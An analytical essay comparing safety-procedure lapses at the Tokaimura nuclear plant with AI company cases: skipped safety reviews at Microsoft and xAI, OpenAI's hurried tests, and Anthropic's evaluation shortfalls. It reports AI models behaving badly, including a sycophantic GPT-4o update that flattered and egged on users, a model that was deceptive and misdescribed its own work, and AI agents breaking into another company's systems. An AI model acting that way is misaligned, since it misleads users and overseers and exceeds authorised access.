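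The precipitation tank was not in any manual. According to JCO, the team leader asked an engineer with a nuclear fuel qualification during the lunch break on 29 September whether the team could use it, and the engineer said yes. The engineer, who was outside the team's chain of command, admitted this, but JCO had not been able to confirm it with the team leader. Clefs CEA adds that company rules made consulting the safety managers optional and that the engineer saw no need to.

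Nuke Info Tokyo's *JCO Criticality Accident* suggests that inspection tours by the regulator, the Science and Technology Agency, were another reason for avoiding the column. This is plausible because mixing in the column needed extra pipework that the agency had never approved. But it seems to conflict with the NRC's finding that the agency had not inspected the plant since 1992, unless the tours were too informal to count as inspections.

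None of these accounts mentions any earlier use of the tank for mixing, so the seven batches of 29 and 30 September were very probably the first mixed in it. If so, the step that killed the two men had no record of success. Workers had used the buckets and the column successfully, but that was not evidence that a wider vessel would be safe.

Two of the three workers had never run the process, and the third had only a few months' experience of it. JCO had laid off about a third of its staff within the previous year and had not made the Joyo solution for about three years. The workers were used to 5 per cent enriched uranium, for which Clefs CEA gives the limit as 16 kg, almost exactly what they put in the tank. Clefs CEA concludes that they applied the same limit to the Joyo solution. The NRC says only that they either did not know the right limit or did not heed it. At the later trial, some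 of the defendants said they had believed a solution was less likely than a powder to go critical, when in fact it is more likely to.

### An accident that was not supposed to be possible

When the government licensed the building, its safety review found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". This was a reasonable conclusion about the equipment, provided everyone used it as the licence described. The NRC points out that the conclusion depended heavily on people following procedures. But once the regulator and the company had accepted the conclusion, neither saw much need to check whether people were following the procedures.

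Japan's general safety guidelines required precautions wherever a mistake might cause a criticality accident. The review had found no such possibility, so JCO did not have to install a criticality alarm, and the national plan for nuclear disasters did not cover the plant. JCO gave the building's staff a session on criticality in September 1994 and none afterwards, even to newcomers. In 1997, after a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant nearby, the regulator considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because JCO had reported no incidents, though JCO was hiding its departures from the licence and so was unlikely to report any.

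On the day of the accident, the premise mainly delayed the response. Ordinary gamma-ray alarms sounded, and the staff gathered at an assembly point where radiation turned out to be far above normal. JCO had no neutron detectors to show whether the reaction was continuing, and no boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and keeps a reaction from restarting. Both had to come from other nuclear sites. About four and a half hours after the accident began, the mayor asked people within 350 metres to leave. About 90 per cent of the 200 or so who left had received less than 5 millisieverts, roughly two years of natural background radiation, and none had received more than 25.

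The two men at the tank needed to be told beforehand that it could go critical. The NRC thinks the accident would in all likelihood not have happened if they had known. A better alarm would hardly have helped them, because they probably received most of their dose in the first moments.

In March 2003 a court fined JCO one million yen and gave suspended prison sentences to six of its managers and supervisors. Nuke Info Tokyo complained that the trial never properly examined the officials who had approved the building, or the customer, which had asked for uniform lots knowing that the licence did not cover the mixing. One of the officials who carried out the safety review had been on loan from the customer.

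### What 22 accidents in processing plants had in common

The 2000 edition of Stratton's review was about to be printed when the accident happened, and was delayed to include it. Tokaimura was the 22nd known criticality accident in a plant that processed nuclear material, as opposed to a laboratory where people bring material close to critical on purpose. The 22 accidents killed nine people, and all but one involved a solution or slurry.

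The authors found more than one cause in each of the 22 accidents. Human action was the dominant cause in all of them, and equipment failure played a minor part or none. They traced no accident to a specialist's faulty calculation. They found that supervisors, senior managers and regulators shared some responsibility in every case. They admit these judgements are partly subjective, because investigators seldom recorded what the operators were thinking.

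An accident at a reprocessing plant in Idaho in October 1978 shows how the causes combined. A leaking valve had been letting water into a chemical tank for about a month. The recorder that would have shown the rising level had run out of paper weeks before, and a density alarm shown on the plant's drawings had never been installed. The staff were working from an old copy of the procedure, which lacked the instruction to take a sample before each transfer. The valve was the only part that broke, and any of the other precautions might have revealed the problem. Nobody was seriously exposed.

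Two months later, at the Siberian Chemical Combine, an operator under pressure to move plutonium ingots quickly broke the rules by asking a colleague to help. The colleague had no written instructions and put a second ingot into a container meant for one. The first operator came back and added two more without checking. He lost both arms up to the elbows because of the resulting burst of radiation.

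The review also shows that such accidents became much rarer. There were none in the first decade or so, then about one a year in both the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and about one every ten years in each since the mid-1960s. Fifteen happened in the nine years from 1957 to 1965 and six in the 34 years from 1966 to 1999, so the yearly rate fell by a factor of about nine.

The paper credits several changes. Plants hired specialists whose only job was to prevent criticality, and experts drew up national standards and published better data on critical masses. Plants also replaced their vessels. Before the first Soviet accident, in 1953, nearly all the process vessels in Soviet plants had shapes that could go critical, because those shapes allowed more production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of them.

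The changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Most of the accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when production mattered more than almost anything else, and the review does not compare the number of accidents with the amount of material processed. Some of the fall may therefore reflect less hurried production. Still, the new vessels very probably made a large difference, because a narrow column stays safe even when an operator loses count of the batches.

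That protection works only if people keep using the column. The authors recommend designing equipment that is easy to use, which they think might have prevented the accident at Tokaimura, where the safe vessel had its drain 10 cm from the floor. They also want supervisors to ask themselves, "When was the last time I saw the job being performed properly?" They advise companies and regulators to encourage staff to report their own mistakes, and to put learning from those mistakes ahead of punishment. In at least one of the 22 accidents, a worker died because a supervisor was trying to bring a process back within its limits before management found out.

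## AI releases that went round a review: Microsoft in 2022 and xAI in 2025

The closest AI parallels to the Tokaimura accident are cases in which a company released a system to the public without an approval that its own procedures required. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing chatbot in India that reportedly contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. According to insiders, the two companies' joint safety board had not approved the test. In May 2025 xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, admitted that somebody had bypassed its review process to change the instructions of its chatbot, Grok.

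Microsoft and xAI were releasing and running products, whereas Slotin took his shortcut while measuring a hazard. The two cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how researchers behave during a test. They are better evidence of whether a veto like the one Schreiber proposed in 1946 works in a company that is in a hurry.

### The safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that it and OpenAI had set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. For each review, staff prepared a file on how they had looked for risks and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran a separate check on any product it built with the model.

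The companies did all this well before any regulator asked for it. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the joint review. That is compatible with the reports about India, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test there began.

### What is known about the test in India

Microsoft's experiment in India began before the safety board existed. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" there in late 2020. The chatbot's code name was Sydney. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that a user in India complained in November 2022 of disturbing replies from Sydney, and that Microsoft confirmed Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and within days it was unsettling users in much the same way.

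Microsoft's statement to Semafor described how the test began, but not which model was running two years later. The question came up again in June 2024, when nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy in a New York Times report that The Japan Times (2024) also carried. Microsoft at first denied that the India test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had.

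The evidence that the safety board had not approved the test comes largely from people inside OpenAI. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, interviewed insiders for a book about the company and published an excerpt in 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell OpenAI's directors. Mowshowitz summarises the same excerpt more harshly in *OpenAI #12*, writing that Altman allowed Microsoft to start the test. In that case he would have shared in Microsoft's breach, not just kept quiet about it. Both summaries rest on Hagey's reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

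TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) treats the deployment in India as established and counts it among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in November 2023. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the test used GPT-4. The test also very likely lacked the safety board's approval, but Altman's part in it remains an allegation.

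### Other approvals that former directors and executives dispute

Hagey also writes that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that the safety board had approved only one. A director who relied on Altman's word would have had no reason to ask about the other two.

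A third claim concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether that was true, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. According to Hagey, the company's head lawyer also denied having given that advice.

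This is fairly strong evidence that Altman misreported the lawyers' advice, intentionally or not, but much weaker evidence that anyone skipped a required review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one, but The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he asked a witness to assume this. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, calls the decision to leave out the safety board itself "not crazy". A new version of a model that the board has already reviewed may need less scrutiny, but someone other than the person who wants to release it should decide that.

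The witness was David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. He answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His fee is a reason for caution, but his answer is sound. Most releases go well, so directors who judged skipped reviews by the outcome would learn to tolerate them.

In May 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Toner as saying that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, making it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working. OpenAI responded by pointing to a law firm's review of Altman's firing. The review, which Fortune (2024) had reported in March, found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

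The two positions are compatible. The directors could have fired Altman because they no longer believed him, without thinking that any particular product was dangerous. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The law firm's finding explains why they acted, but it does not settle whether the safety board approved the test in India. The trial, which was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, does not settle that either. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal.

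### How serious the breach in India was

Exactly which rule Microsoft broke is uncertain, because its description of the safety board dates from 2023, the year after the test. Under that description, trying GPT-4 on members of the public looks like a first release. A product team might have seen it as putting a new model into an experiment that had been running since 2020. That is a guess, but JCO's workers made a similar change at Tokaimura when they moved a familiar mixing step from a narrow column to a wide tank.

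OpenAI's directors had the most authority over the company but seem to have known the least. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Altman apparently told the directors nothing about the India test, whereas NASA's senior reviewers had at least received a shortened version of the booster group's conclusions.

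Two years of testing earlier models gave little evidence of how GPT-4 would behave, because it was a different and more capable model. The testing record was not clean either, given the user complaint of November 2022, though it is unclear which model wrote the replies in question.

Microsoft has a good argument for listing gradual release among its safety measures for Bing. Small public tests can reveal problems while few people are using the product, and ordinary users say things that professional testers do not think of. The approach resembles bringing a core towards critical in small steps, but it works only if somebody acts on the readings. A user in India complained roughly three months before the wider launch, and the chatbot still had the same fault in February. Microsoft's later safeguards included a limit on conversation length, the kind of fix that a careful reading of the early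 complaints might have suggested.

Nobody could measure how close GPT-4 was to being dangerous. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability levels at which a review was due, but a model that reached one was not necessarily harmful. Toner described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She also said that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If its early reviews were slapdash, missing one may have made the India test little less safe. The breach still made the board less useful as a check, because a product team had found that it could go ahead before a review.

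The users in India bore the immediate risk. The known harm was hostile and unsettling conversation, which is far less serious than a lethal dose of radiation. Mowshowitz suggests there was also a more lasting effect, because records of Sydney's behaviour entered the data that companies use to train later models and so plausibly influenced all of those models. This is hard to test, but if it happened, the widely published conversations of February 2023 probably contributed far more than the small test in India.

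### The unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI's case is simpler in one respect, because the company itself said that somebody had bypassed a review. It concerned Grok's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. A company can change a system prompt without retraining the model, and the change can affect every conversation at once. One person with access can therefore alter what a chatbot tells a very large number of people within minutes.

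Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt that Grok used on X, Musk's social network. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) describes how Grok then answered dozens of posts with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that this violated its policies and that whoever made the change had circumvented the existing code review for prompts.

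In a similar incident three months earlier, in February, Grok's instructions included an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineering lead blamed an employee, and the company reversed the change after users pointed it out. Users also noticed the May change, when the odd replies began appearing in public.

xAI made three promises in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that anybody could read and criticise them. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers round the clock and deal with problems that automated systems missed.

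The second promise implies that an employee could still change the prompt alone in May, although the February incident had exposed that weakness. Los Alamos had also relied on rules after Daghlian's accident and turned to physical barriers only after Slotin's. Such a barrier is much easier to build in software, because a company can set its systems to reject any change that a second person has not approved.

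xAI did not publicly identify the person responsible, and as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted, it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a junior employee evaded the reviewers or a senior one overrode them. The remedies would be different. A technical lock stops the junior employee, but a senior one may be able to order somebody to open it.

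Outsiders also cannot tell how often people at xAI changed the prompt without a review. People noticed the two known cases because Grok's answers were so strange. A subtler change might have gone unnoticed, and the person who made it would have seen that as proof that the review was unnecessary.

Neither incident brought Grok near a capability threshold, because the changes affected what it said about politics and not what it was able to do. The harm fell on the public, who read false claims about racial violence, and not on the person who made the change. The weakness could still have mattered for more dangerous subjects, because companies rely partly on system prompts to make a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can rewrite a prompt on their own may also be able to remove some of the model's protections.

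### Whether xAI's controls held

Publishing the prompts was an improvement, since outsiders could compare Grok's behaviour with its stated instructions. The researcher Renée DiResta, however, thought it might prove to be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to keep audit trails and to disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour after training. Her proposals would cover a gap in xAI's promise, because a published prompt does not show who approved it or prove that it is the one actually running.

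The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May was the cause. In July, less than two months after the promises, Grok posted statements praising Hitler on X. According to TechStory, this was days before Musk introduced a new model, Grok 4.

The July posts do not show that somebody had bypassed the review again, because reviewers can miss faulty instructions. A chatbot can also pick up bad behaviour from its training or from the posts it reads, and locking the system prompt would prevent neither. The monitoring xAI had promised was the clearest failure. It was supposed to catch bad answers quickly, whatever their cause, but Grok's statements became news before the problem was under control.

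Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed during Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's lawyers prompted her to say it and she called it a "speculative opinion".

Microsoft tested Grok 4 in July while considering whether to offer it to customers of Azure, its cloud computing service. Earlier that year, it had added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Azure unusually fast. This time its testers reported "ugly" safety findings, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which draws on reporting by The Verge. Microsoft limited Grok 4 to a private preview for selected customers. The review worked partly because Microsoft could refuse to distribute the model, whatever xAI wanted.

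## OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o and the update it withdrew

At xAI, someone bypassed a review that the company said it wanted. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, by contrast, were short because the company's leaders had set a launch date that left about a week for them. A shortcut that management approves is in some ways harder to correct than one that a person takes without approval. The company can't fix it by finding a culprit or restricting access, and an employee who complains is questioning a decision rather than reporting a breach. The shortened test can also become the standard for the next model, because everybody has seen the company accept it.

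### One week of tests

GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, gave OpenAI its first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers had fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Three people said anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could keep to its launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

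The party is weak evidence, though it is the most memorable detail, because staff expected the model to pass and parties have to be planned in advance. The fixed date matters more, because it set the time for testing before anybody knew what the testers would find.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed with the company's leaders, including Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had tested the model extensively to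 meet its commitments to the White House.

In OpenAI's favour, the company reports in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because the red-teamers saw the model at different stages of training, while the hurried week probably began when the preparedness team received the version meant for release.

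The fallback plan set OpenAI's tests apart from Slotin's demonstration, where nothing was in place to catch the shell. But the plan protected the launch date as well as the public, and it would have worked only if a problem showed up within the week and somebody recognised it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

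Nobody in the article named a minimum testing time that OpenAI had missed, so Held may well have been right that the company kept its commitments. Outsiders had little to check his claim against at first, because OpenAI didn't publish the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) until 8 August, about three months after the launch. The company has since been quicker, and published the GPT-6.2 card on launch day.

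OpenAI may have rushed safety work before GPT-4o as well. William Saunders, a research engineer who left the company in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The preparedness team member said the staff came out of the GPT-4o tests saying, "Let's not do it again."

### Days instead of months

The next public report of short tests came nine months later, in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, eight people told the newspaper that staff and testing groups recently had just days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose headline quotes a current tester, adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

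The report has eight sources, so it is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But the comparison with GPT-4 is less fair than it looks, because testers of later models could probably reuse much of what they had developed for earlier ones.

OpenAI published a second version of its framework four days after the article appeared. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shortened tests, a spokesperson pointed to the new version. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent releases, and that experts would still carry out "deep dives" to check that these evaluations measured the right things. Automated testing explains how a test could take days without being careless, but it does not resolve the complaint that particular tests had become less thorough.

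A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". An employee in that position would struggle to show that a test was too short even by the company's own standards.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some were asking it for deeply personal advice.

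The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

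This can happen even if nobody changes the main signal's weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the signal carries 60 of 100 points. If the company adds a new signal worth 20 points, the main signal's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent.

OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. The results of the automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also measuring deception and invented facts, but mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like the update.

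Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and discouraged the behaviour in its published principles. No test before launch measured it, however, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the favourable numbers.

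OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these "subjective flags" alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. Willison (2025) quotes the relevant passages at length.

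OpenAI gave the user trial too much weight. It had trained the update partly on user ratings, then relied partly on users' preferences to check it. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both, so the flaw itself would produce a good trial result. Like Thiokol's engineers on the night before Challenger's launch, the expert testers could not quantify their unease. But they were judging the model by a different standard from the users, so their unease was more informative than its vagueness suggested.

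The case is less clear-cut because OpenAI does not say how many testers were uneasy, who made the decision, or how often testers had felt something was off before a launch that turned out fine. If that happens with most updates, blocking every one of them would be impractical. But OpenAI could have delayed this update long enough to find out what was bothering the testers, and it mentions no deadline that prevented this.

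By Sunday 27 April, real use had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can withdraw a model far more easily than a laboratory can undo a dose of radiation. That is a fair reason to accept more risk with an update like this one, but not when a few days of access could cause lasting harm.

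### What OpenAI changed, and a launch it cancelled

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability, even on the basis of impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also concluded that no launch was "small", and said it would announce minor updates and their known limitations. None of these changes set a minimum time for testing.

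The promise about behaviour was seriously tested in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but fell short on staying within what users had authorised.

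The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that bad behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI. But the company had unusually strong reason to be careful, because in July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed tests, whereas the April 2025 update passed them and only the experts were uneasy. The cancellation therefore does not show what OpenAI would do if experts had doubts about a model that passed its tests.

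### Testing time in late 2026

OpenAI now releases models in quick succession. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, published a safety card for an update to two related models on 7 October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI tested each finished model for six months, as it reportedly did with GPT-4, its models would be several generations old by the time it released them.

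The best public information on testing time comes from outside testers. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, but only a week with the updated launch candidates before its final report was due. OpenAI's own team had about a week to test GPT-4o.

| Model | Testers | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's evaluators | Six months, according to City AM |
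| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week, according to the Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Outside red-teamers, using successive versions | Several months, according to the OECD page |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks from access to release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 22 days from access to release |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show a steady trend. The later ones look better than the days reported in April 2025, but an outside group may get more or less time than OpenAI's own testers.

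### What the framework requires

OpenAI's rules leave the length of testing to judgement. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests of every covered model before release. These tests measure stand-ins for dangerous abilities, and a score above a preset level suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group may then ask for a deep dive, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

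The main text sets no minimum number of days for either kind of test. The group should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and OpenAI's leaders can reject them. The framework covers incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, so it very probably did not apply to the flattering update.

The clause on rivals covers safeguards, not testing time. If another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

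Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause but quoted only the sentence that allows the adjustment. The conditions are stricter than that sentence suggests. Their weakness is that they let the least careful rival set the minimum and let OpenAI judge whether the overall risk has grown. Competition can also shorten OpenAI's tests without the clause, because no rule sets how long they must last.

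OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. In August 2026 it found early signs that Astra might reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework.

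On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, so OpenAI had apparently not updated the framework before giving the rating. It had said it expected to make the update but had not promised to. Still, the framework's wording has caused trouble elsewhere, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The pause remains important evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up training time to improve its safeguards.

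It is less clear who does the assessing now. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Whether a shorter test is a worse one

OpenAI's defence is partly right. A company can run automated tests in parallel and repeat them on every version of a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated red-teaming and retested the model against weaknesses found in earlier rounds, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). SecureBio reported its most important finding on GPT-6.2 Astra within four days. A longer A/B test of the flattering update would probably have produced more praise from users.

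The defence fails for subtle flaws, by the same arithmetic used for Slotin's repeated runs. If automated tests have a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw each day, a week of testing will miss it only about 8 per cent of the time. A subtler flaw that an expert has a 3 per cent chance of noticing each day will go unnoticed for a week 81 per cent of the time, for 22 days about half the time, and for six months less than 1 per cent of the time.

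These chances are invented, but automation helps most with flaws that somebody has already thought to test for. It may also help experts find other flaws by freeing them from routine work, as long as the company gives them that time instead of using it to launch sooner.

Some parts of a test are slow however many computers a company has. Slotin could not make his neutron count level off faster, and a laboratory study of whether a model helps people do biology takes as long as the experiments themselves. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a short test is more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it.

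The company also needs time to act on the results, and testers need time to check the fix. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards before releasing the model in April 2026, and that its own external red-teaming confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. SecureBio retested GPT-6.2 Astra after OpenAI changed it, so a schedule of about three weeks can allow time for a retest.

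The deep dives are meant to check the automated tests, so they could settle much of the argument. If OpenAI published how often the two disagreed, outsiders could judge how much it loses by relying on the faster tests. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published the day before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, describes another approach. Four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors already there before a model is finished have less need to fit all their work into the last few weeks before a launch.

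## Anthropic's departures from its own test procedures

Anthropic has disclosed most of its known lapses itself, in policy updates, system cards and risk reports, whereas OpenAI's hurried tests became public mainly because employees talked to newspapers. Anthropic's disclosures are the closest thing to a public record of an AI company departing from its approved tests near its own capability thresholds. The number of lapses disclosed may reflect candour as much as carelessness, so it is a poor basis for comparing Anthropic with companies that disclose less.

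Some of these departures were choices that saved time, and others were mistakes that went unnoticed for months. The mistakes weren't shortcuts, but they can spoil a test just as thoroughly.

### The first review, in October 2024

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and reviewed its own compliance a year later. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it admitted "a small number of instances" in which it had not met the full letter of the policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and replaced some placeholder tests without being clear about how and where to record the change. Some evaluations had left out standard ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

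ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes a fuller list from the policy itself, including one shortfall missing from the announcement. The old policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a test should give warning early enough for Anthropic to scale a model up about sixfold before it became dangerous. In one area, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish that margin.

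Anthropic judged that all the lapses it found posed minimal risk, because it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and the results still showed its models far enough from the thresholds. The first two arguments are sound, since a delay of three days matters little when tests are due every three months. The third is weaker, because that distance was measured partly with tests run without full elicitation. In 2024 the models were probably so far from the thresholds that this made no difference, and Anthropic thought better techniques would have raised their performance only slightly.

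Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track compliance. More flexibility makes sense when a rule would penalise people for spending three days improving a test. But the same conduct may then no longer count as a breach, which makes a record of compliance harder to interpret.

### Opus 4.6 and the tests that stopped ruling things out

By February 2026 the margin below one of Anthropic's thresholds had shrunk. At the time, a model would reach that threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had passed most of the automated tests the company used to rule this out.

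In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of software run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard tools and more than double that, 427-fold, with an experimental set-up. On a wider set of research tasks it scored 0.612, and a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule the threshold out. It fell short on a few tests, including one on writing a compiler, where it passed 66 per cent of the harder checks but needed to pass 90 per cent.

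Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, asking whether better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic gave the final result as 0 of 16.

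Checking answers that looked odd was reasonable, and the staff knew the work and the model well. But Anthropic did not report going back to the other eleven, and questioning only the people who said yes could lower the number of yeses but not raise it. The company had not set a pass mark before the survey. Staff judgement was also imprecise. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, though some of that spread must reflect differences between their jobs.

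Anthropic used the same survey in its February risk report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

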